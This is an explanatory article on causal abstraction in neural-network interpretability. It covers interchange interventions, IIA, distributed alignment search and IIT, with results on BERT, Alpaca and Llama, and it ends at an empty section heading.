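# Causal abstraction as evidence that neural networks implement structured algorithms

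## The claim that networks only have statistics, and how causal abstraction tests it

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs for its training examples. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps that the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, and researchers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about how to describe those steps. Some hold that a network picks up regularities in its data and contains nothing that should be called an algorithm. Others think that training can produce a network that works through definite intermediate steps, as a hand-written program does.

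Causal abstraction is a theory that lets researchers test part of this disagreement by experiment. Under the theory, a simple model, such as a short algorithm, faithfully simplifies a detailed one, such as a network with millions of weights, when interventions on the simple model and the corresponding interventions on the detailed model have matching effects. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues, who began this work at Stanford University, apply the theory by overwriting part of a network's internal state during a computation and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

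### The sceptics' arguments

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus developed a detailed version of the sceptical case in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He starts from ordinary computer programs. A program that multiplies the cost of an item by the number ordered performs an operation over variables, because it does the same thing whatever the two numbers are. Marcus argues that people also perform operations over variables. To show this, he looks for functions where memory cannot help because every new input has a new output. The simplest is identity, where the output repeats the input.

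When people see 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and are asked what goes with 1111, they answer 1111. Marcus trained a small network on this task using only numbers ending in 0. The network had a separate input node and output node for each digit. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110.

The cause is back-propagation, the standard training procedure, which changes each weight according to its contribution to the error. The change to a weight leaving an input node is multiplied by that node's activation, so if a node stays at 0 throughout training, its outgoing weights never change. The weights entering an output node change only according to the error at that node. Learning to copy three columns therefore does not teach the network to copy the fourth, whose correct output was 0 in every example. Marcus calls this training independence. He grants that the network's answer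 is a sound induction from its training data, though people make a different one. Practising the last digit in another task does not help either. He trained a second network to invert all 16 four-digit numbers and to copy only those ending in 0, and it still could not copy 1111.

Marcus's conclusion is limited. He accepts that such networks can represent rules, but argues that back-propagation will not find the general rule from partial data. A single connection with a weight of 1.0 computes identity for any number, and one with a weight of 2.0 doubles any number. A larger network may or may not have weights that copy every digit. If it does, it has "essentially the same wiring diagram as a digital logic chip". So on his own account, whether a particular trained network operates over variables depends on its weights, and finding out requires examining them.

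Marcus's later remarks on language models are less guarded. In an essay in his newsletter, he counts them among systems that "lack explicit variables and operations over variables" and so fail beyond the space of their training examples. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he allowed that they are extremely good at approximating how humans use language, but said that approximating a function is not learning it. He restated the argument in June 2025 in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a comment in Communications of the ACM on a paper from Apple, where he wrote that networks generalise within their training distribution but that their generalisations "tend to break down outside that distribution". The 2001 derivation covers only networks with a particular encoding and a particular gap in their training data, so it does not establish that language models lack variables. The general premise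 is also in dispute. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) say researchers have commonly asserted that networks generalise only to items that share features with familiar ones, and they set out to show otherwise.

A second line of scepticism starts from the training data. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that a language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained on text has no access to meaning because text supplies only the form. In their view, the model's output seems coherent because readers automatically interpret language as if someone meant something by it. They call the model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to the probabilities with which they combine, without communicative intent or a model of the world. They also cite experiments in which models had exploited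 spurious cues in tests of language understanding, and careful changes to the test data removed those cues.

Milder positions are common too. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do. Even so, it could still compute in some orderly way of its own.

### Four claims under one phrase

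*Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the usual dismissals of language models: they only match patterns, rephrase material from the web, parrot, or retrieve entries from a massive look-up table. People use these interchangeably, and use "mere statistics" to cover all of them, although they involve at least four separate claims.

- Networks learn from statistics. This is true, and no party to the dispute denies it. It concerns where the weights came from and leaves open what they now do.
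- Networks have no intermediate variables. Nothing inside them stands for a quantity such as a partial sum and serves as that quantity in later steps.
- Networks fail on new cases, at least on cases unlike those in their training data.
- Networks grasp no meaning, however well they handle the forms of words.

Causal abstraction directly tests the claim about intermediate variables. It also gives weaker evidence about whether a network will handle new inputs correctly. If a network adds three digits by summing two of them and then adding the third, it treats 4+5 and 3+6 the same once it has the partial sum, whatever the third digit is. A look-up table with 1,000 rows would give the same answers to the 1,000 possible problems, but no reason to expect a right answer to any other. A match on familiar inputs makes success on new ones more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a network could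 compute the partial sum correctly on familiar inputs and incorrectly on unfamiliar ones.

The test does not show how the network learned or whether it means anything by its output. If Bender and colleagues are right, a network might add by a perfect algorithm and still have only the forms of numerals to work with.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues first set out to challenge the common assumption that systematic causal analysis of networks is beyond reach, rather than to answer Marcus or Bender. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), they write that high-level causal explanation is a standard that "may be thought quixotic for complex neural models", and they use a case study in natural language inference to show that researchers can meet it. They found that the network in that study only partially realises the structure of the algorithm.

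As its title indicates, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) draws a wider conclusion, about neural networks in general. It applies a technique called DISCOVER to networks that manipulate sequences of letters and to a language model given arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks. A general conclusion needs support from many networks and tasks, and the test that Geiger and colleagues devised covers one network and one algorithm at a time.

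In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that causal abstraction is what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Their proposal assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, which they acknowledge some philosophers deny. Someone who denies it can accept every experimental result as a causal match and still require more before calling it an implementation.

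### Adding three numbers

The 2021 paper introduces the method with the example of a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third. This algorithm computes S = x + y, sets w = z, and outputs S + w.

That algorithm is a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule that computes each one from others. The network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations of its neurons, and its rules come from the weights. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and computes everything downstream as usual. For example, if we fix S at 9 while z is 3, the algorithm outputs 12 no matter what x and y are.

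The hypothesis is that some location in the network, call it L₁, plays the part of S, and that another, L₂, plays the part of w. Nobody knows in advance which pattern of activity in L₁ would mean "9", so an experimenter cannot simply write a 9 there. An interchange intervention gets round the problem by borrowing the pattern from another run:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4,5,6), and record the state at L₁.
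2. Run it on a base input, (1,2,3), but replace the state at L₁ with the recorded one and let the network finish.
3. Do the same to the algorithm. S takes its value from the source, 4+5, and w keeps its value from the base, 3. The output is 4+5+3 = 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the swap had the effect the hypothesis predicts. If L₁ held only x, the network would output 4+2+3 = 9. If the output didn't depend on L₁, it would stay at 6.

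One swap is weak evidence, though, and this one is weaker than it looks because each digit of the source is 3 larger than the matching digit of the base, so replacing any two base digits with their source counterparts adds 6. The table shows the output for several things that L₁ might hold, using the original source and a less regular one. It assumes that the network adds any inputs missing from L₁ to the value L₁ holds.

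| What L₁ holds | Source (4,5,6) | Source (4,6,9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

The second source separates all six possibilities. Separating them generally takes many pairs of base and source. Geiger and colleagues require the two outputs to agree for every pair, which for three digits means a million ordered pairs. They require the same of L₂ and w. If both requirements are met, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

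Real networks rarely pass this test perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. When the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing, and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

A score should be compared with what a location that doesn't hold x + y would get. In the adding task, with digits drawn at random, a location that holds only x would match the prediction for x + y in 10% of swaps, those where base and source have the same y. A location that the output ignores would match in 6.7%. Chance agreement is much higher when there are two or three possible outputs instead of 28. The 2021 paper therefore pays particular attention to pairs where the swap should change the answer.

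### The general condition

The discussion so far has assumed a correspondence between the network and the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes it explicit with an alignment map that has two parts. The first sorts the neurons into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the leftover neurons that correspond to no variable. The second translates each pattern of activity in a variable's group into a value of that variable.

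They prove that every such map breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For the adding network, we ignore the neurons outside the inputs, L₁, L₂ and the output, treat all the neurons in L₁ as a single variable, and count every pattern that arises from a sum of 9 as the same value. Because of this last step, the hypothesis requires that swapping in the pattern left by 4+5 has the same effect on the output as swapping in the one left by 3+6, even though the two patterns may look quite different.

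Write N for the network and A for the algorithm. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) its translation into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation of a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. "Solve" means running a model and collecting the values of all its variables. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network when, for every intervention i that has a translation,

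$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into a state of the algorithm, we must get the same state as if we had translated the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

In the example, i sets the input to (1,2,3) and L₁ to the state recorded for (4,5,6). The first route runs the network to its end, then uses τ to translate its activity into S = 9, w = 3 and an output of 12. The second route uses ω to translate the intervention into "set the inputs to 1, 2 and 3, and set S to 9", then runs the algorithm, which produces the same values.

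In an interchange analysis, researchers use the algorithm to interpret the recorded state. S is 9 for the input (4,5,6), so they take the state that this input produces at L₁ to represent 9. This interpretation can fail. If L₁ held only x, the inputs (4,5,6) and (4,1,6) would produce the same state there, although S is 9 for the first and 5 for the second. No mapping from states at L₁ to values of S could then be right for both, so the algorithm would not be an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

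The groups also don't have to consist of whole neurons. The 2025 paper describes a small model where two neurons carry two binary values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so overwriting either neuron disturbs both values. Rotating the coordinates back makes it possible to change each value separately, and the theory allows this kind of change of coordinates before the swap. How much freedom of this kind the theory should allow is disputed. The
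question is an old one in the philosophy of computation, where "triviality arguments" persuaded many that a mapping between states alone is too loose a standard.

Since the exact condition either holds or fails, Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version:

$$\mathrm{Stat}_{\,i\sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(A_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]$$

Here P is a probability distribution over interventions, Sim scores how well the two end states agree, and Stat reduces the scores to one number. IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, and Stat is the average.

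IIA loses information by averaging over swaps and by comparing only outputs. The average can be 95% whether the misses are scattered at random or all fall on sums above 15, and in the second case the network is doing something else with large sums. Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019 to take the largest mismatch instead, which would expose this kind of failure, but then a single bad swap determines the score. Comparing only outputs also makes IIA a somewhat weaker check than the equation, which covers the intermediate variables as well. If the algorithm contains a variable that never affects its output, IIA can't confirm or refute that part of the algorithm.

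### What a probe cannot show

An older way to look for variables inside a network, which takes less computation, is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the value of a variable from the activations at some location. If a probe can predict x + y from L₁, then the activations there carry information about the sum, but this doesn't establish that the network computes x + y there and then uses it.

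The 2021 paper gives an example network small enough to check by hand, with three hidden neurons. The first computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third holds z. Their weights to the output are 0, 1 and 0, so the output copies the second neuron. On the input (1,2,3), the three neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Probes for x + y on the first neuron and for z on the third succeed perfectly, so someone relying on probes would find every variable of the algorithm.

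If we replace the 3 in the neuron for x + y with 9, its value on the source (4,5,6), the output remains 6, but the algorithm predicts 12. Over random pairs, the neuron's IIA for the variable S is 6.7%, which is the score expected by coincidence for a location the network ignores. The neuron encodes x + y but has no influence on the answer.

A probe measures correlation, so it can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Much of what a network receives stays readable at later stages because nothing erased it, and a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the variable from the values that determine it. This happens in larger networks too. In the language inference study, probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly all the locations that Geiger and colleagues examined, but interchange interventions found only a small number where that relation affected the network's answer.

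## The case that trained networks implement symbolic algorithms

That language inference study mainly examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Geiger and colleagues asked whether BERT had learned to compare two sentences phrase by phrase, as a logical procedure would. Researchers have since asked similar questions about general-purpose language models and a small network that judges whether things are the same. In their results, agreement between network and algorithm ranges from perfect to almost none.

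### Inference between sentences with several quantifiers

Each problem pairs a premise with a hypothesis, both generated from templates, and the network must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The task is hard because quantifiers such as "every" and "not every" interact with negations, adjectives and adverbs.

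The algorithm that supplies the correct answers is tree-shaped. It starts at the bottom by comparing the words in matching positions, then combines these comparisons into relations between larger phrases until it reaches the relation between the whole sentences. For instance, "angry baker" entails "baker", but "every baker eats" entails "every angry baker eats", because "every" reverses the direction of entailment.

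In the hardest version, the training set contains the minimum a simple symbolic model would need to get every test answer right. BERT, already trained on ordinary text, scored 88.5% on the test. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions, scored 46.3%, despite getting 99.4% of its training examples right. Without its earlier training, BERT reached only about 49%, so the gap between the two networks is not due to design alone.

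Geiger and colleagues tested the tree one node at a time. For each node, they wrote a simplified algorithm with a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two phrases at that node. They looked for a location in the network that functioned as this variable. BERT has 12 layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token (a word or piece of a word). Trying every location was infeasible, so they tried a few dozen for each node, mostly at the positions of the words the node covers.

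Suppose the base input pairs "some happy baker" with "no baker", which is a contradiction. Here the first noun phrase, "happy baker", entails the second, "baker". Suppose the source input pairs "every happy person" with "some happy baker", where the second noun phrase is taken to be the narrower one. Swapping the source's relation into the base has the same effect as changing the base to "some baker" and "no happy baker". Both can be true, so the algorithm's answer changes from contradiction to neutral. If the swapped vector carries the relation between the noun phrases, the network's answer should change too.

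The researchers sampled 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and ran the swap on all million ordered pairs. Besides the average success rate, they used a stricter measure based on a graph of the examples, in which two examples are joined if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers. They looked for the largest clique, a set of examples that are all joined to each other. Within a clique, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. A clique counted only if at least one swap inside it should change the answer, which rules out locations that don't affect the output. The table gives the size of the largest clique for each node, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

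| Relation held by the variable | BERT | BiLSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Subject adjectives | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Subject nouns | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Negations | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Adverbs | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Verbs | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Verbs with their adverbs | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Object quantifiers | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Object adjectives | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Object nouns | 8.8 | 0.7 |
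| Object noun phrases | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation and everything after it | 11.8 | 0.9 |

The best result is for the object noun phrases, at a location in BERT's fourth layer above the premise's object adjective. The clique there contains 383 examples, and the other 617 don't fit into it. A clique of this size is a demanding test, because all 146,306 swaps between different members have to succeed. But the researchers picked it out after seeing the results, and most of its swaps may be ones that should leave the answer unchanged.

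Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 nearby algorithms, each with a variable covering one or two fewer words or one more. None did better, though one that added the premise's subject noun reached 37.2%, so the experiment barely distinguishes it from the original. They conclude that BERT "partially realizes" the structure of the logical algorithm, and these figures support no stronger claim. The training also matters, because both networks learned to label every pair of matching phrases as well as whole sentences, so the intermediate relations were among their training targets. Even so, the BiLSTM shows almost no sign of using these relations.

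### Same or different

A much cleaner correspondence between network and algorithm came from a task psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. Given two pairs of objects, the network must output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm computes an intermediate variable for each pair, representing whether its objects match, and then compares the two variables.

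Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small three-layer network on this task, with a random vector standing for each object. It answered perfectly, including on objects absent from its training data. The random vectors gave every input node nonzero values during training, whereas Marcus derived a failure for a case in which one input node stayed at 0 throughout.

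They looked for groups of neurons that held the two variables but found no good match. A search through blocks of neighbouring neurons reached an IIA of 60%, and another way of assigning whole neurons reached 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. But two variables can share the same neurons, each as a different pattern across them, as in the earlier example with tilted axes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such patterns. It works on the vector of activations at a chosen layer:

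1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the vector each time.
2. Rotate both vectors by the same matrix, R, so that each new coordinate mixes many neurons.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable in the base's rotated vector with those from the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and use gradient descent to adjust R so that the two agree more often.

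Steps 2 to 4 give the network the vector

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps the rest. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The search changes only the alignment map.

The same paper gives a tiny example of such a tilted network. The network computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons, whose values are the inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20 degrees, and outputs true when these values add up to more than 1.8. The neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base (0,1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source (1,1). If p comes from the source, the algorithm outputs true. Copying the first neuron's value from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs false. If we first rotate both vectors back by 20 degrees, they become (0,1) and (1,1). Copying the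 first coordinate then gives (1,1), which rotates forward to 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, so the network outputs true, as the algorithm does.

On the equality task, DAS found a rotation of the first layer with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that stores both variables (whether the first pair matches and whether the second does). An algorithm that stores only the first variable reached 99%, as expected if the network computes both. A third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step, never exceeded 55%.

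These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps used to fit the rotation, so some of the agreement could come from the fitting. As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights. IIA stayed at chance in small networks and rose only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The equality networks had only 16 or 32 neurons in a layer, so fitting is unlikely to explain a perfect score. DAS would also work with other invertible maps instead of rotations, and researchers later reran the equality task with non-linear ones.

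Even with a perfect score, the swapped coordinates could contain the first two objects themselves rather than whether they match. Swapping the objects would also swap whether they match, and a later layer could do the comparison. To test this, the researchers fitted a second rotation inside the part of the vector that represented "the first pair matches" and looked for the identity of the first object. IIA was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. The network had apparently computed whether the objects matched by that layer and no longer kept the first object there in a form that could be swapped separately.

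The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model on a simpler inference task, where the premise and hypothesis differ in one word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "a man is talking to someone in a car", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the relation. DAS matched BERT perfectly to an algorithm with one variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation. But the coordinates for the word relation could be split into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so they stored the two words separately rather than a relation computed from them.

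### A price range in Alpaca

BERT and the equality network were both trained specifically for the tasks they were tested on. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first to test a general-purpose language model without further training. The researchers used Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, and prompted it to say yes if an item's cost fell between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time on ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide. The researchers excluded other widths because the model made too many errors on them.

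They compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. To find matches, they extended DAS to also learn how many coordinates each variable needs. The table gives the best IIA across the layers and tokens they tried, and the approximate score with a random rotation.

| What the algorithm computes first | Best IIA | Random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
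| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range itself, as a single unit | 72% | 60% |

Suppose the question in the base prompt is whether $1.50 lies between $2.00 and $6.00, and the price in the source prompt is above its lower bound. After the swap, the first algorithm outputs yes because it treats $1.50 as above the lower bound. Alpaca gave the predicted answer in about nine out of ten such swaps, including some where that answer was wrong for the base prompt. The first two algorithms are compatible, since a network that checks both bounds also checks the lower one. The other two algorithms did only modestly better than a random rotation.

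The checks on new prompts are more persuasive than the scores because they test whether a rotation fitted to one set of prompts works on another. Wu and colleagues fitted the rotation using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 95%, the same as Alpaca's accuracy on that range. IIA was 83% both when they put unrelated text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the "True" or "False" prompts, the match weakened in the top layers at the final token, where the model would have to turn its result into a particular word.

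Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. Scores reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on every check. On prompts that Alpaca normally got wrong, the algorithm with both bounds still reached 71%. They suggest that the model may use the same mechanism on those prompts and narrowly miss the right answer.

This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the bounds separately and uses the results. But it concerns one simple task and reveals little about how the model makes each comparison. The researchers could only test algorithms they had thought of, and they note that even an algorithm that matched perfectly might not be the only correct one.

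### Answer positions and carried digits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that try to locate the parts of a language model responsible for its behaviour. Half of the benchmark measures how well different methods find the variables of a proposed algorithm. The models tested date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so they are far smaller and weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

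For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. Swaps can separate the two steps. Suppose the base labels its options A to D, and the source labels its options W to Z and has the right answer second. The model should answer B, the base's second letter, if the swap transfers the position, and X if it transfers the letter.

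The algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable for the carried 1. This variable is 1 for 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, and 0 for 30 + 47, because they add up to only 7. If we run the base, 17 + 25, with the carry from 30 + 47, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42.

The table gives results for Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell shows the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The middle column is for a method that selects individual neurons, and the last is for swapping the whole vector.

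| Variable | DAS | Chosen neurons | Whole vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer position, questions about an object's colour | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, school science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a named city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 53 (62) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because it is the only method they compared that uses the algorithm to guide how it builds features. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique that learns features without such guidance, did no better than plain neurons. On the colour questions, DAS also located the answer position in two smaller models, with best scores of 93% and 100%, so the evidence that models first select a position and then retrieve the letter comes from more than one model. The algorithm doesn't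 explain how the model determines which position is right, which is most of the difficulty of a science question.

Attempts to locate a variable for the carried digit failed. Llama-3.1 gets 96% of the additions right, and the benchmark uses only problems that the model answers correctly, so arithmetic mistakes can't explain the low score. On Gemma-2, a smaller model from Google, the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that either these models have no carry variable or they represent it in a non-linear way that a rotation can't isolate. Llama-3.1 processes a two-digit number as a single token, so it doesn't have to add digit by digit as people do on paper. The benchmark results alone don't show which explanation is right, and researchers have since returned to the question.

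The result also shows that DAS doesn't confirm every algorithm it is given. Carrying the 1 is the obvious hypothesis about addition, but DAS could not make it fit well, even with billions of parameters to work on.

### Building the algorithm in

In all these experiments the network's weights stay as training left them. Interchange intervention training (IIT) changes the weights until the network matches an algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, first choose a location L in the network for a variable V of the algorithm. They then adjust the weights θ to reduce

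$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\; N^{\theta}_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here b is the base and s is the source. The first term is the algorithm's output when V takes its value from the source, and the second is the network's output after the corresponding swap. DAS uses the same kind of objective but adjusts the rotation and keeps the weights fixed. If the IIT loss reaches zero for every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

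A network can need interchange intervention training (IIT) even when all its outputs are correct. One small network computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons, one meant for each input, and outputs true if their sum exceeds 1. The first neuron's value is 0.45 on (1,0), and the second's is 0.50 on (0,1). The network is correct on all four inputs. But if it runs on (0,1) with the first neuron's value taken from (1,0), the sum is 0.95 and it outputs false, while the algorithm outputs true. The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps this way, and a single IIT update fixes all six.

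The paper's image task uses grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which other digit the network must read: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and the test measures whether the network can handle them there. With standard training, a common image-recognition network scored 99.1% on the training images and 0% on the test. IIT raised the test score to 93.9% and raised IIA on the test from 20.6% to 94.9%.

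The network with standard training had a fairly good IIA of 88.8% on its training images but failed completely on new ones. This failure fits Marcus's complaint about back-propagation well, since what the network learned about a digit in one place did not carry over to another. IIT overcame the failure with the added assumption that the four places hold the same type of variable, which allowed swaps between places during training. Without those swaps, the test score was 0.09%.

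Geiger and colleagues also got much of the improvement without intervening on the network's internal states. They made new training images by swapping quarters of existing ones and used the algorithm to label them. The network trained this way scored 90.9% on the test. The image result shows that a network can be made to implement this algorithm, and that doing so helps, but standard training had not produced it.

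A later experiment returned to the task with several quantifiers, using a variable for the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. When BERT was trained with IIT at a suitable layer, its accuracy and IIA both reached nearly 100%. When it was trained on extra sentences instead, its accuracy was just as high, but its IIA for the same variable was very low. Only the version trained with IIT used the algorithm's variable at the location tested.

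## The objection that one network matches many algorithms

A match between a network and an algorithm is weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm if the same network would match many other algorithms equally well. Philosophers raised this worry about computation in general before anyone tested it on trained networks. Geiger and colleagues trace the best-known versions to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). Both attacked a simple definition under which an object carries out a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the paired states occur in the same order.

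Almost any object can be matched to an algorithm if we are free to choose the labels for its states. A rock in the sun, for example, goes through a series of different physical states. Suppose we label its state at noon "S = 3" and its state a minute later "output 6". Under these labels, the rock has added 1, 2 and 3 by the algorithm from the first section. Under other labels, it would be multiplying or playing chess. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because, if every object carries out every computation, we learn nothing from hearing that a particular object carries out a particular one.

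David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the definition ignores structure. In his version, a computation's state has several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails because it has no part that plays the role of S, whose value would have changed the "output" if it had been different. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, which interchange interventions test. This requirement excludes the rock, but it doesn't guarantee that each network matches only one algorithm.

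### Two algorithms in one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can build XOR from simpler logical steps. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", then outputs 1 if only the "or" holds. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then outputs 1 if either holds. On the input (1,1), both algorithms output 0, but the intermediate values are 1 and 1 in the first and 0 and 0 in the second.

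The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers chose two candidate algorithms and tried placing their intermediate variables on different groups of neurons, with different rules for which activations meant 0 and which meant 1. They found 159 distinct placements with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They had a similar problem when they worked in reverse, first isolating parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

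They then trained many networks of different sizes on various logic gates. Among networks with at least one perfect placement, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Under 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. This may be because a network trained on more gates has fewer spare neurons where rival algorithms could be placed.

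Language models learn far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer rival matches for their size, but nobody can list all the possible matches in a network that large. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, and ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why. The toy task is also unusually easy to match. Ignoring added noise, XOR has four inputs and 16 ordered pairs of base and source, compared with a million pairs for adding three digits. The count of 159 also treats one algorithm found in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a second location doesn't weaken the claim that the network implements that algorithm. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms both got perfect scores.

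This objection gives little support to the view that networks contain no structured algorithm, since both candidate algorithms have intermediate variables and both passed the test. It is mainly a problem for researchers who want to know which algorithm a network uses.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether that question needs a single answer. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If explanations are meant to predict and control a network, two of them might likewise both be acceptable. One option is to choose the simplest, but in these experiments simplicity didn't narrow the choice to one. Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as most algorithms still fail the test.

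### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm does pass if researchers may use any invertible alignment map they like. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
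- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead the network to give it.
- The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

These requirements are weak. Sutter and colleagues prove, for instance, that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely meet the second one if we ignore rounding.

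The adding network shows how the proof works. In this example, the base is (1,2,3), the source is (4,6,9), and the hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y.

1. Recode the layer's state so that every new coordinate, taken alone, identifies the whole input. There are more than enough real numbers to give each input on the list its own value.
2. Assign one coordinate to S. For the source, this coordinate identifies (4,6,9), so we can read it as S = 10.
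3. Swap that coordinate into the base. It now identifies (4,6,9) while the other coordinates still identify (1,2,3). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so nothing yet fixes which network state it should translate back into.
4. Choose any unused state that makes the network output 13, which is what the algorithm predicts.

Doing this for every mixture gives an IIA of 100%. Someone who thinks the network adds y and z first can follow the same steps and choose a state that outputs 16. The map is in effect a look-up table of the algorithm's answers, and it works as long as the network's later layers can produce each output. A rotation can't be built this way because it applies one linear rule to all states, so we can't choose separately where it sends each mixture.

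### High scores on untrained networks

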